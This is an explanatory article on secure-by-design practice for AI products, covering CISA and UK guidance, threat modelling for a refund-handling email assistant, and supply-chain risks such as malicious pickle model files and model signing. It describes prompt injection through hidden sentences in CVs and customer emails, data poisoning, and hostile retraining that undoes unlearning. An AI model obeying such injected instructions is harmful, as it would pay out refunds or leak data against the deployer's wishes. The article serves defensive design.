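# Secure-by-design practice for AI systems and the role of transparency in evaluating AI risk

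## What "secure by design" means and how AI products differ from other software

Secure by design is an approach to making technology products in which the maker, rather than the customer, is responsible for security from the first plan until the product goes out of service. Software companies have commonly shipped products, waited for someone to find the vulnerabilities, and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance to change this practice, and they expanded it that October. The guidance also applies to makers of artificial intelligence (AI). It is harder to say how well an approach designed for conventional code fits a product whose behaviour comes from training, and what outsiders need to know about an AI product depends partly on the answer.

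### The 2023 guidance

CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI wrote the October edition, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, counterparts in eleven other countries and a network of response teams in the Americas. CISA's announcement said the guidance was for makers of AI systems and models, among others. The guidance is not binding, but Axios, in *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design*, described it as a step towards the Biden administration's aim of making manufacturers liable for vulnerabilities.

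The agencies call a product secure by design when its maker has built it to "reasonably protect" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. They concede with the word "reasonably" that such products will still have vulnerabilities. Their main argument is that a small number of root causes produce a large share of vulnerabilities, so a maker who removes one cause removes many flaws at once. The work begins with a risk assessment and a threat model, which is a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and which safeguards counter each method of attack. The work also requires several layers of defence, so that the failure of one control does not expose the whole system.

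Secure by default, one part of secure by design, means that a product resists common attacks as delivered, with the important protections turned on at no extra charge. The agencies compare these protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car. They object to default passwords shared by many devices, extra charges for security logs or for connecting a company's single sign-on service, and "hardening guides", manuals that leave customers to correct the maker's unsafe settings.

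The first of three principles is ownership of customers' security outcomes, which means that a manufacturer judges itself by what happens to its customers rather than by what it spends on security. If attackers break into a customer that had left a protective feature off, the agencies want the manufacturer to explain whether the feature would have stopped the attack and to consider turning it on for everyone, free, rather than refer the customer to the manual. One reason is that a few manufacturers can correct a setting once, whereas millions of customers, many of them small organisations short of money and expertise, would each have to find and correct it alone.

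Under the principle of radical transparency and accountability, the agencies ask companies to publish information that few software makers publish: outlines of their threat models, the share of customers on the latest version, and complete entries in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), including the root cause of each flaw. They warn against holding a high CVE count against a company, since a company that looks harder for flaws finds more. They also respond to the objection that openness gives attackers a roadmap, arguing that attackers manage well enough without one. They call the evidence for this overwhelming but cite none in that passage, and the argument is more convincing for disclosing a company's working methods than for disclosing the details of an unpatched flaw.

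The agencies call for leadership from the top because choosing between a safer product and an earlier release is a business decision that engineers usually have no power to make. The agencies want companies to publicly name a senior executive in charge of security, report regularly to the board, cover security in the annual report, and consider customers' security when deciding promotions and pay.

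### Removing a class of flaw

SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites, shows what the agencies mean by a root cause. Suppose a shop's website asks for a visitor's name and looks it up in a database. A careless programmer has the site paste the visitor's text directly into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the database receives the programmer's command and the visitor's text as a single string. It treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as a command.

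A patch for this flaw might strip quotation marks from the name field, but the address field, which somebody else wrote, would still be vulnerable, and the name field would still admit any version of the attack that the filter misses. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (CISA and FBI, 2024) describes such filtering as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to bypass, and recommends parameterized queries. In a parameterized query, the program first sends the database a command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database fixes the command's structure. The program sends the visitor's text separately, and the database treats it only as a name to search for, whatever it contains. If the company's shared code library makes this the normal way to query, and reviewers reject code that goes around it, one programmer's mistake no longer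 exposes the database.

MySQL, a widely used database, has offered the technique since 2004. Yet CISA and the FBI issued their alert because attackers had just exploited a SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. Some software makers had still not adopted a complete technical remedy after two decades, which is a good argument for the principle about leadership.

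### The parts of a machine-learning product

Consider a product that screens job applications, an example that recurs below. One company, the developer, trains a language model. Another, the deployer, builds the model into a screening service, and a recruitment firm is the customer. The product has these parts:

- Training data is the text or other material from which the developer's training program derives the model.
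- Weights are the numbers that result from training. They determine what the model does, and whoever has the file can run the model.
- Input is everything the model receives in use: the deployer's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV.
- Output is what the model returns, whether a score, a paragraph, a piece of code or a request to use a tool.
- Tools are the things the product can act on, such as email, a calendar or the applicant database. A model that uses tools to take actions over several steps is an AI agent.
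- Surrounding software is all the rest: the login page, the code that assembles the input and acts on the output, the libraries and the servers.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and machine-learning specialists, uses "AI model" for the learned parameters alone and "AI system" for the model together with the components around it. This distinction helps in classifying attacks. Someone who wants an AI system that screens job applications to pass a bad one could plant material in the training data, replace the weights, hide a sentence in the CV, or steal an administrator's password and change the score by hand. Unlike password theft, hiding a sentence in the CV is not a familiar attack on conventional software.

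### Lai and Spring's argument

In August 2023, two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI needs no separate doctrine because it is a type of software. Machine learning uses statistical reasoning to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, which makes it powerful, but it is still software. They conclude that AI should therefore be secure by design, and that the practices the security community already expects in design, testing, vulnerability handling and retirement also apply to AI, with some additions in areas such as data management.

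They also observe that AI engineers have too often skipped this work, and that pressure to release products will tempt them to skip more. For example, programs that open model files should guard against code hidden in them. Flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, as other software flaws do, and models and data should appear in the bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

The last premise concerns attackers. Lai and Spring grant that some problems are specific to AI, such as adversarial inputs, which can make a car's vision software misread the road or hide an object from a security camera. They also accept that these differ in practice from the input-checking failures programmers already know. But an attacker who uses adversarial inputs wants to change the model's output, and can also do that by breaking into the underlying computer through a known vulnerability. They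 conclude that problems specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

The conclusion follows only if someone who would attack the model could instead break in by the ordinary route at least as easily.

Vulnerability records lend the argument some support. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components associated with large language models (LLMs). Five researchers reviewed them by hand, reconstructing attacks to see whether the model had to be involved. It did in 41 cases, about 1.4 per cent. Of those, 51.2 per cent had the top severity rating, a far larger share than among the conventional flaws used for comparison. In 20 of the 41, the surrounding program executed code or expressions that the model had generated. For example, an attacker could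 induce an agent in the Langroid toolkit to write a malicious formula into a data query, which the program then evaluated, possibly giving the attacker control of the host computer. Although this attack requires the model, not executing text from an untrusted source is a long-established defence against it.

However, these databases catalogue defects in code, so figures such as the 1.4 per cent describe the software around a model well but are a poor guide to how often attackers go through the model itself. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 advisories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models. When they read 100 of the advisories for how an attack would proceed, they classed 20 per cent under excessive autonomy or permissions and 18 per cent under manipulation of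 the model through its input. The standard fields of an advisory record neither category. A weakness in a model's weights has no faulty line of code and often no corrected version, so it may never enter such a database.

### Three differences

**Training produces behaviour that nobody specified.** Musser and colleagues trace AI vulnerabilities to the interaction of training data with the training algorithm. Developers find this interaction hard to predict before training the model, and hard to test afterwards because the range of possible inputs is so large. It can even be unclear what counts as an attack. A person wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be trying to evade it, or may be shielding their eyes from the sun. Engineers therefore have to characterise such a system's behaviour instead of reconstructing it from code, a change described in *Accountable partial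 understanding* (2026).

Spring returned to this objection in November 2024 in *AI Red Teaming*, written with a CISA colleague, Bawa. They answer that conventional software is unpredictable too. Timing errors in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s and were hard to reproduce. In 2021, changing about one byte of network traffic could give an attacker control of a machine running the NGINX web server. They also cite Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide non-trivial properties of what arbitrary programs do.

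This argument is persuasive as a defence of applying established testing methods to AI, but less persuasive about design. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. A programmer can still write a particular program so that a particular property is easy to establish, as with a parameterized query. Developers have no comparable way to construct the weights of a large language model.

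**Instructions and data share one channel.** The screening product gives the model its instructions and the CV as one sequence of text. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work here. Parameterized queries make a database keep commands separate from stored values, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Training the model to favour the deployer's instructions, or marking the CV as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't enforce that separation. David C thinks the problem may never be fully solved in the way SQL injection was, and that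 designers should limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

**Faults that a model has learned are often hard to patch.** Musser and colleagues observe that correcting a model may require expensive retraining, worsen its performance on harmless inputs, or not be feasible at all, so companies are more likely to keep running systems with known vulnerabilities. Experiments on "unlearning", the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, support this. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a small Llama model forget a set of facts until it answered none of them correctly. They then retrained it on a tenth of those facts and tested it on others from the set. In the worst case, its accuracy rose above 60 per cent. Most of the models recovered some of the knowledge even after harmless further training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that a common family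 of unlearning methods suppresses what a model has learned more than it erases it.

Retraining of this kind requires access to the weights or to a service for adjusting them, so it threatens openly published models most. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that a few dozen steps of hostile training have consistently undone the best current methods. A developer that runs the model on its own servers is better placed because it can replace the model for every customer at once, which is also an advantage over conventional software makers. It still cannot be sure that the replacement is free of the fault, because a cleverly worded input can also bring back suppressed knowledge.

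### What survives of the argument

Most secure-by-design practice also applies to AI products. They depend on ordinary software, and a company that leaves its servers open gains little from a robust model. Practitioners have moved towards this view. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) report on a meeting of 12 participants from six US government agencies. Some participants held that anyone who analyses these systems as AI, and not as software, misses most of the problem. McKinney and Python (2026) likewise point to long-standing security practice in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, which responds to news of AI breaching websites.

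Leaving the model until last is a mistake because not every attacker can exploit ordinary software vulnerabilities instead. The job applicant has no password and perhaps no skill at breaking into servers, but the product invites her to send text. The model is therefore her easiest way in, however many vulnerabilities the servers have. The more untrusted material a product reads and the more tools it can use, the less sense it makes to secure the model last. Four months before the CISA post, Musser and colleagues, with Spring among the workshop's organisers, warned that the abundance of ordinary vulnerabilities should not distract anyone from acting on those of AI. Models also need protection from theft, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) questions whether methods from traditional software are enough to protect their weights, which can represent billions of dollars of training and do serious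 harm in the wrong hands.

Secure by design therefore has two aims in an AI product. In the surrounding software, the maker can still remove whole classes of flaw. For the model, the maker has to assume that some hostile inputs will succeed and place its guarantees outside the model, in permissions and in conventional code that checks outputs before anything acts on them. CISA and its allies have moved in this direction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which they wrote jointly, describes agents as inheriting the weaknesses of language models and also being open to existing cyberattacks. In a passage that ASIS International quotes, the agencies tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour from agents and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

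### Three audiences for transparency

With enough patience, a reviewer can work out much of what a conventional program will do from its source code. A model's weights cannot be read this way, so reviewers rely on test results, knowledge of the model's training, and the safeguards around it to judge risk. Companies cannot safely share all of this information with everyone. The joint guidance describes benefits to direct and indirect customers, supply chains and the industry, but for AI it is more useful to distinguish between the public, customers and confidential evaluators.

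The public includes the job applicant, who never chose the product, as well as researchers, journalists and legislators. They need to know what the product is for, which dangers the company tested for and what it found, what has gone wrong since release, and where to report a flaw. Their concerns may differ from the company's. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that vendors tend to address technical vulnerabilities, while most public incidents concern harmful content.

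Customers, including deployers that buy from developers, need information they can act on: the product's components and their versions, the permissions it requires, the weaknesses its maker could not remove and expects customers to contain, and notice when the model changes. They often don't get this information. Practitioners mostly leave security out of machine-learning documentation, largely because they are unaware of the risks, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). The officials Hamer and colleagues heard from complained of software vendors who supplied incomplete component lists or said they could not supply any, and of AI models whose training data outsiders could not see. One official had resorted to requesting a supplier's source code and drawing up the list from that.

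Confidential evaluators examine a product under agreed terms to check whether the company's public account is true. They may need direct access to the model, records of the training data, the full threat model, evidence of the company's internal security, and details of unfixed flaws. The agencies' reply about roadmaps is weakest here. A conventional software maker can publish a vulnerability once customers have the patch, but an AI developer with no patch for its model would be publishing a working attack. More of the decisive evidence about an AI product is therefore likely to stay confidential, so the public needs to know instead who the evaluators were, what the company let them see, and whether it could alter their findings.

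## Working out threats and setting security requirements before building

A maker that cannot guarantee what a model will do has to decide early what the rest of the product must prevent. Makers usually do this by drawing up a threat model before writing much code. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, defines some basic terms. An attacker exploits a vulnerability to have an impact on an asset, which is anything of value, and an impact that hurts people is a harm.

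### A refund assistant, threat by threat

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle its customer email. The shop is a deployer, meaning it rents a language model from a developer and writes the surrounding software. Its program takes each email from the mailbox, adds the shop's standing instructions and sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either a reply to the customer or a request to use one of two tools. One looks up orders and the other issues refunds.

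The shop's team first lists its assets. The obvious ones are the money the refund tool can pay out and the customers' names, addresses and purchase histories. The list also includes the program's keys to the order database and the payment service, its standing instructions and its logs. Logs are easy to forget, but they contain the full text of every email and might be as useful to a thief as the database.

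Next the team draws a diagram of how data moves and marks each boundary where it passes from something outsiders can influence to something the shop relies on. Incoming email crosses one such boundary. A lookup in the seemingly trusted order database can also bring hostile text to the model, because customers write some of its fields, such as delivery notes and gift messages. The most important boundary is between the model and the refund tool. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the stranger may have influenced its output, so the team has to treat a refund request from the model as if the stranger had made it.

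The team then lists attackers and their routes. A dishonest customer wants his money back on goods he intends to keep. A stalker wants an address. A criminal group wants the whole database, and an employee who can edit the standing instructions might loosen them for a friend. A checklist helps the team notice routes that nobody has thought of. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, use one called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Applied to the shop, it yields six questions:

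- Could someone forge a customer's email address?
- Could someone alter the order notes that the model will read?
- Could a customer deny having asked for a refund, with no record to settle the matter?
- Could a reply contain somebody else's order?
- Could a flood of long messages run up the bill for the model or bury genuine complaints?
- Could an email obtain a refund that its sender has no right to?

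The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes a customer-service chatbot among its examples and suggests two further exercises. One is to ask what would happen if the assistant used its tools in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. In the shop, a refund tool that works without a prior lookup would let the model refund an order it never checked. The other is to show a security specialist the full list of tools and permissions and ask what harm they could do.

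The team can use ratings of likelihood and harm to decide what to fix first, but averages can mislead. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 emails a day, one in 1,000 carries a hidden instruction, one in ten of those works, and a typical refund is £80. The expected loss is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × £80, or £16 a day, which seems too little to justify an engineer's time. But successful attacks on a model tend to cluster. A customer who finds wording that works can post it on a forum, and if 500 people with recent orders use it successfully overnight, the shop loses £40,000. The team should therefore consider the possible loss in a single night as well as the daily average when rating the threat.

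Finally, each threat gets a safeguard and a named owner, who is accountable for whether it works. The ratings below are illustrative and describe the product without its safeguards.

| Threat | Type | Likelihood | Harm | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer hides instructions in an email to obtain a refund | AI-specific | High | High | Refund tool checks each request against the order and a spending limit | Payments engineer |
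| The model reveals one customer's order to another | AI-specific | High | High | Lookup tool returns only the verified sender's orders | Data protection lead |
| Someone forges a customer's email address | Ordinary | High | Medium | Customer logs in to confirm a refund | Accounts engineer |
| Text from an email runs as a database command | Ordinary | Medium | High | Parameterized queries | Software engineer |
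| A thief steals the key to the payment service | Ordinary | Low | High | Key that permits refunds only, stored outside the code | Infrastructure engineer |
| Long emails run up the model bill | Both | Medium | Medium | Limits per sender and per day | Operations manager |
| Hostile emails enter the data used to adapt the model | AI-specific | Low | High | Screened data and a saved earlier version | Data scientist |
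| The developer updates the model and its behaviour changes | AI-specific, no attacker | High | Medium | Old version stays in use until the new one passes tests | Product manager |

The team can now write requirements that can be tested, such as "The refund tool shall refuse any amount above what the customer paid, whatever the model requests." A tester can bypass the model, send the tool a thousand excessive requests and count the refusals. "The assistant shall resist prompt injection" is a poor requirement, because no number of tests could establish it. ETSI likewise recommends that designers document each standard safeguard and tie it to specific test cases. The refund requirement does not settle whether a customer deserves a refund at all, so the shop also needs a limit above which a member of staff decides.

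A threat model goes out of date when the product changes. If the shop starts letting customers attach photographs of damaged goods, an attacker can hide instructions in an image. The team should also examine functions it never meant to use. Even if the shop needs only text, the model it rents may accept images, and an attacker can send one unless the program blocks them.

### The 2023 Guidelines, stage by stage

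The shop's exercise covers one moment in a product's life. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and 21 other agencies published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which covers the whole of it. The guidelines draw on the Secure Software Development Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and apply to every kind of machine-learning system. They are mainly for providers that, like the shop, use a hosted model or reach one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The named contributors include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. CISA described the contents as "suggestions and mitigations", so companies do not have to follow them.

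In the design stage, the agencies ask providers to model threats and to be confident that the task needs AI. The shop might find that a web form is enough for order lookups. When a model can trigger actions, the agencies require the provider to restrict which actions are possible, with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. The check inside the refund tool is one such fail-safe.

During development, providers should be able to track versions of their models, data and prompts and restore "a known good state" after a compromise. If an employee rewrites the assistant's standing instructions on a Friday and refunds double over the weekend, version control lets the shop see who changed which line and restore Thursday's text. Providers should also safeguard model files and training data at this stage.

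One requirement for deployment is that providers give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. If a software company sold the refund assistant to a hundred shops, each shop would need those logs to find out which emails had led to bad refunds.

During operation and maintenance, the agencies want providers to test major updates as they would test new versions, because changes to the data, model or prompt can affect how the system behaves. When the developer offers a new model, the shop reruns its collection of hostile emails before switching. The developer can help by giving early access to the new model and keeping the old one available for a while.

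The Guidelines address data scientists, engineers and chief executives alike, and leave each company to decide who does what. Zhang and colleagues propose a division of labour in SecMLOps, a framework that builds on machine-learning operations (MLOps), the practice of automating how a company trains, releases, monitors and retrains its models. Each round of retraining can introduce new poisoned data, long after the people who wrote the original threat model have moved on. SecMLOps adds security work to every phase and divides it among eight roles. For example, a solution architect models threats, while a SecMLOps engineer tests the system and responds to incidents. The researchers applied the framework to a pedestrian-detection system and report trade-offs between security measures and performance. They present it as a method to adapt, and a small company that cannot employ eight specialists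 can still make sure that every row of its table has an owner after launch.

### What the UK code and the ETSI standard add

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on the Guidelines and turns much of their advice into numbered provisions. The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for what a company must do to comply and "should" for recommendations. For each principle, the government names the parties mainly responsible: developers, "System Operators" (deployers) and "Data Custodians", who control permission to use data.

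This division of duties matters most for threats that nobody can remove. A developer that cannot resolve a threat has to tell the deployer, who has to take it into account and tell users. The shop's developer would have to disclose that the model may obey instructions in an email. The Guidelines contain the same idea, but the code makes each step a separate duty. The code also requires a company to revisit its threat model when it introduces or changes a setting, and to manage the risk from functions the product doesn't need.

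After a public consultation, the government added a thirteenth principle, which covers the end of a product's life. When the shop retires its assistant, it has to involve whoever controls the data and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. In 2023, the agencies mentioned decommissioning only briefly, in their advice on managing technical debt.

The government took the code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April, with 13 principles that expand to 72 "trackable principles". Its successor is a full European Standard, currently ETSI EN 304 223 V2.1.1. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) gives 8 December 2025 as the date of adoption and 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting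 standard. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January, it also promised a report applying the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

The 13 principles have nearly the same titles as those in the UK code, so the standard mostly adds status. It gives buyers in different countries a common text to put in a contract. In its guide to the earlier specification, ETSI already advised companies building chatbots to ask their cloud and model suppliers for evidence of compliance, though it is harder to say what would count as evidence.

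### Could an outsider test compliance?

Critics object that such guidance is too general to test, and its publishers concede much of this. NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, which helps underpin the 2023 Guidelines, states that the principles are not a comprehensive scheme for grading a system and "do not provide a checklist". ETSI excludes how to verify conformity from the scope of its guide and lets "regularly" mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

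The UK government held a consultation that asked whether its draft code gave enough detail to improve security. *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reports that, of 107 respondents, 45 per cent said yes, 32 per cent said no and 23 per cent did not know. The government described this as a majority in favour, although fewer than half had said yes. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail. The government commissioned an implementation guide but kept the extra detail out of the code because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. It deleted specific time periods from the staff training requirements for the same reason.

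The objection holds more for some provisions than for others. The table below sorts eleven requirements from the UK code and the 2023 Guidelines by who could verify them. The selection shows the range but cannot be used to estimate the proportions in either document.

| Requirement | Source | Who could verify it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | UK code 6.4, "shall" | Anyone, on the company's website |
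| Provide audit logs at no extra charge | Guidelines, deployment | Anyone with the price list and product manual |
| Release hashes, or digital fingerprints, of model components supplied to others | UK code 8.1.2, "shall" | Any recipient, by recomputing the hash |
| Tell users before updating a model | UK code 7.4, "shall" | Any customer, by comparing dates |
| Keep an inventory of assets | UK code 5.1, "shall" | An auditor, by comparing it with the running system |
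| Create, test and maintain an incident plan | UK code 6.5, "shall" | An auditor, from the plan and test records |
| Record the source and date of training data | UK code 8.2.1, "should" | An auditor, by sampling the records |
| Withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure | UK code 2.2, "shall" | Nobody as written: it has no list of attacks and no pass mark |
| Apply controls in line with cost and corporate risk tolerance | UK code 3.1.3, "shall" | Nobody as written: the company sets its own tolerance |
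| Apply "appropriate" restrictions to a model's actions | Guidelines, design | Nobody until someone defines "appropriate" |
| Consider the threat model alongside functionality, user experience and other aims | Guidelines, design | Nobody: any decision is compatible with having considered it |

Whether a provision is compulsory ("shall") or recommended ("should") is a poor guide to whether an outsider can check it. The code requires products to withstand attacks, yet no tester could declare that a product had passed. It only recommends recording the web address and date of each piece of scraped training data, although this is among its most precise provisions. The government's account of the wording is not wholly reliable either. It reported changing the provision on continuous monitoring to "shall" in response to feedback, but the published code still uses "should".

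Some of this vagueness is justified. The same code has to apply to a shop's chatbot, a hospital's appointment service and a bank's fraud detector, and any single figure for how often to test would be wrong for most of them. Attack methods also change faster than standards do. A company can satisfy a detailed checklist and still neglect the one threat that matters to its product, which is less likely if its team has honestly worked through the threats it faces.

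These reasons count against fixing one number for everybody, but a standard could still require each company to write down and defend its own measurable criteria. Under provision 2.2, the shop might commit to a test in which outside specialists write 200 hostile emails, and the shop passes only if no refund above £50 goes out without a person's approval. It could replace "regularly" with "every quarter, and before any change of model". An evaluator could then check whether the shop had kept to its criteria, and could also dispute them, for instance by arguing that £50 is too high for a shop whose typical order costs £20.

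ETSI's EN 304 223 refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for evaluating systems against its provisions, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that document as still in development in January 2026. The same month, ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a separate method for automated and continuing checks on AI systems, reasoning that a single audit soon goes out of date when a system keeps changing. Automation makes a check easier to repeat, but someone still has to supply a criterion that a machine can evaluate. For the least specific provisions, that criterion has to come from the company's own threat model, so an evaluator needs to see that model.

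## Protecting model files, software dependencies and training data

The shop with the refund assistant rents its model, so the developer looks after the model file. Suppose the shop switches to running an open model on its own server to save money. An employee finds one on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, downloads it, installs the libraries it needs, trains it a little further on old customer emails and connects it to the mailbox. The shop now depends on a chain of suppliers, and an attacker could interfere at several points.

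| Step | What an attacker could do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer collects training data | Plant documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour | Screening the data and recording its sources |
| The developer publishes the model | Replace the file, or upload a malicious one under a similar name | A signature that the shop checks |
| The shop loads the file | Hide commands in it that run on loading | A format that holds only data |
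| The shop installs libraries | Slip malware into a new version | Fixed versions, and a delay before updating |
| The shop trains the model further | Get hostile examples into the training set | Screening, and a saved earlier version |
| The finished weights sit on a server | Copy them | Limits on access and on outgoing data |

### Model files that can run code

Most machine-learning work uses Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object. One instruction fetches a function by name, others set out its arguments, and another calls it. In a legitimate model file, that function might turn a block of bytes into a table of weights. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use the same sequence to fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and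 call it with a command of their own. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model produces any output, and has the same access as the program loading it.

Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in 2022. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes its layout. The file begins with the length of a header, then the header lists each block of weights by name and data type, and the weights follow. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a file contains no code for the loader to run. Like parameterized queries, this design removes a class of flaw instead of relying on someone to recognise hostile commands.

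The restriction also means a safetensors file cannot describe the model's architecture. The code that assembles the network comes from elsewhere, usually a library, and the shop still has to trust it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on configuration files that trigger code during loading even though the weights are untouched.

Speed gives teams little reason to stay with pickle. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared the formats on 11 models and found that safetensors loaded each one 1.24 to 1.87 times faster. Pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times faster at writing files of about a gibibyte or more. A team that saves its progress many times during training might therefore prefer pickle internally, but it can convert the finished model to safetensors once before publishing it.

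Estimates of how common pickle is depend on which models the researchers count. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle files in about 44.9 per cent of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues counted only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 9.3 per cent of 10,023. The earlier sample includes old models that people still download, so the difference between the two figures overstates any fall in use over that time. But most publishers of popular new models now seem to avoid pickle, and *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes safetensors as the default for many leading language models.

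Files in the older pickle format will be around for some time. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering only pickle drew more than 400 million downloads a month, and those offering both pickle and safetensors drew 1.7 billion. The download counts for the mixed repositories do not show which format people loaded.

If the shop needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can use a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has used one by default since version 2.6. This is what CISA and its partners mean by secure by default. However, the loader would block at least one model in 15.4 per cent of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, had turned the restriction off so that their own models would load.

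The other option is to scan the file first. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' tests. Staff who get false alarms on one in four harmless files will probably start ignoring them. PickleScan and two rivals also failed to scan any of the test files that hid a pickle program in packaging PyTorch could open but the scanners could not. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of harmless ones, but they had assembled the benchmark themselves.

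Malicious model files appear to be rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a scan of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face that flagged 23, about one in 3,400. Manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The scan cannot show how many malicious files it missed.

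Few developers seem to check where the models they use come from. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged, many for unsafe loading, and found references to 3,757 of them (22.1 per cent) in open-source projects. None of the recurring patterns they extracted from the code that used these models verified a model's origin. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and a search for common patterns would miss a few careful teams. Still, the finding shows that checking is not routine, and a warning on a model's web page has little effect if the programs that load the model never check for it.

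### What a signature proves

Safetensors prevents a file from running commands but doesn't stop somebody from replacing the weights. Signing addresses that problem. The tools of Sigstore, an open-source signing project, work roughly as follows, according to the documentation for its model-signing package (*model-signing 1.1.1*) and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

1. **Hashing.** The developer's program computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file in the model. Changing a single weight gives a completely different one.
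2. **Signing.** The program signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Sigstore can tie the signature to an online identity, such as an email account, so that the developer has no long-lived key to guard.
3. **Recording.** Sigstore enters the signing event in a public log called Rekor. The log is append-only, meaning that its operators can add entries but not alter or remove old ones.
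4. **Verifying.** After downloading the model, the shop's program checks that the signature is valid, that it belongs to the expected developer and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list.

If all the checks succeed, the shop has exactly the files that the named developer signed. If an attacker breaks into the model hub and swaps the weights, the last comparison will fail. An attacker who steals the developer's identity can still sign a bad model, but the signature will appear in a log that the developer can check for signatures it did not make.

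The check on who signed a model is easy to leave out. An attacker can sign a malicious model under his own name, and a program that accepts any valid signature would accept it. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the tool, therefore have the user specify whose signature to expect.

A valid signature proves who signed a model file and that the file has not changed since, but it does not show how the model behaves. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists among the risks of open models that a model may be replaced with malware or trained on poisoned data. Signing the finished file guards against replacement but not poisoning, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the result in good faith and every signature check would succeed.

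Model signing has also only begun to spread. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard signature format for models. It reports integrating the format into NVIDIA's model catalogue and, as a prototype, into Google's Kaggle. A signature protects only those who verify it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that developers commonly do.

### How attackers published a signed release of LiteLLM

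The shop's software needs protection as much as its model does. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface, and the shop might use it to switch between its own model and a rented one. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a version with malware that stole passwords and access keys. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account of the attack.

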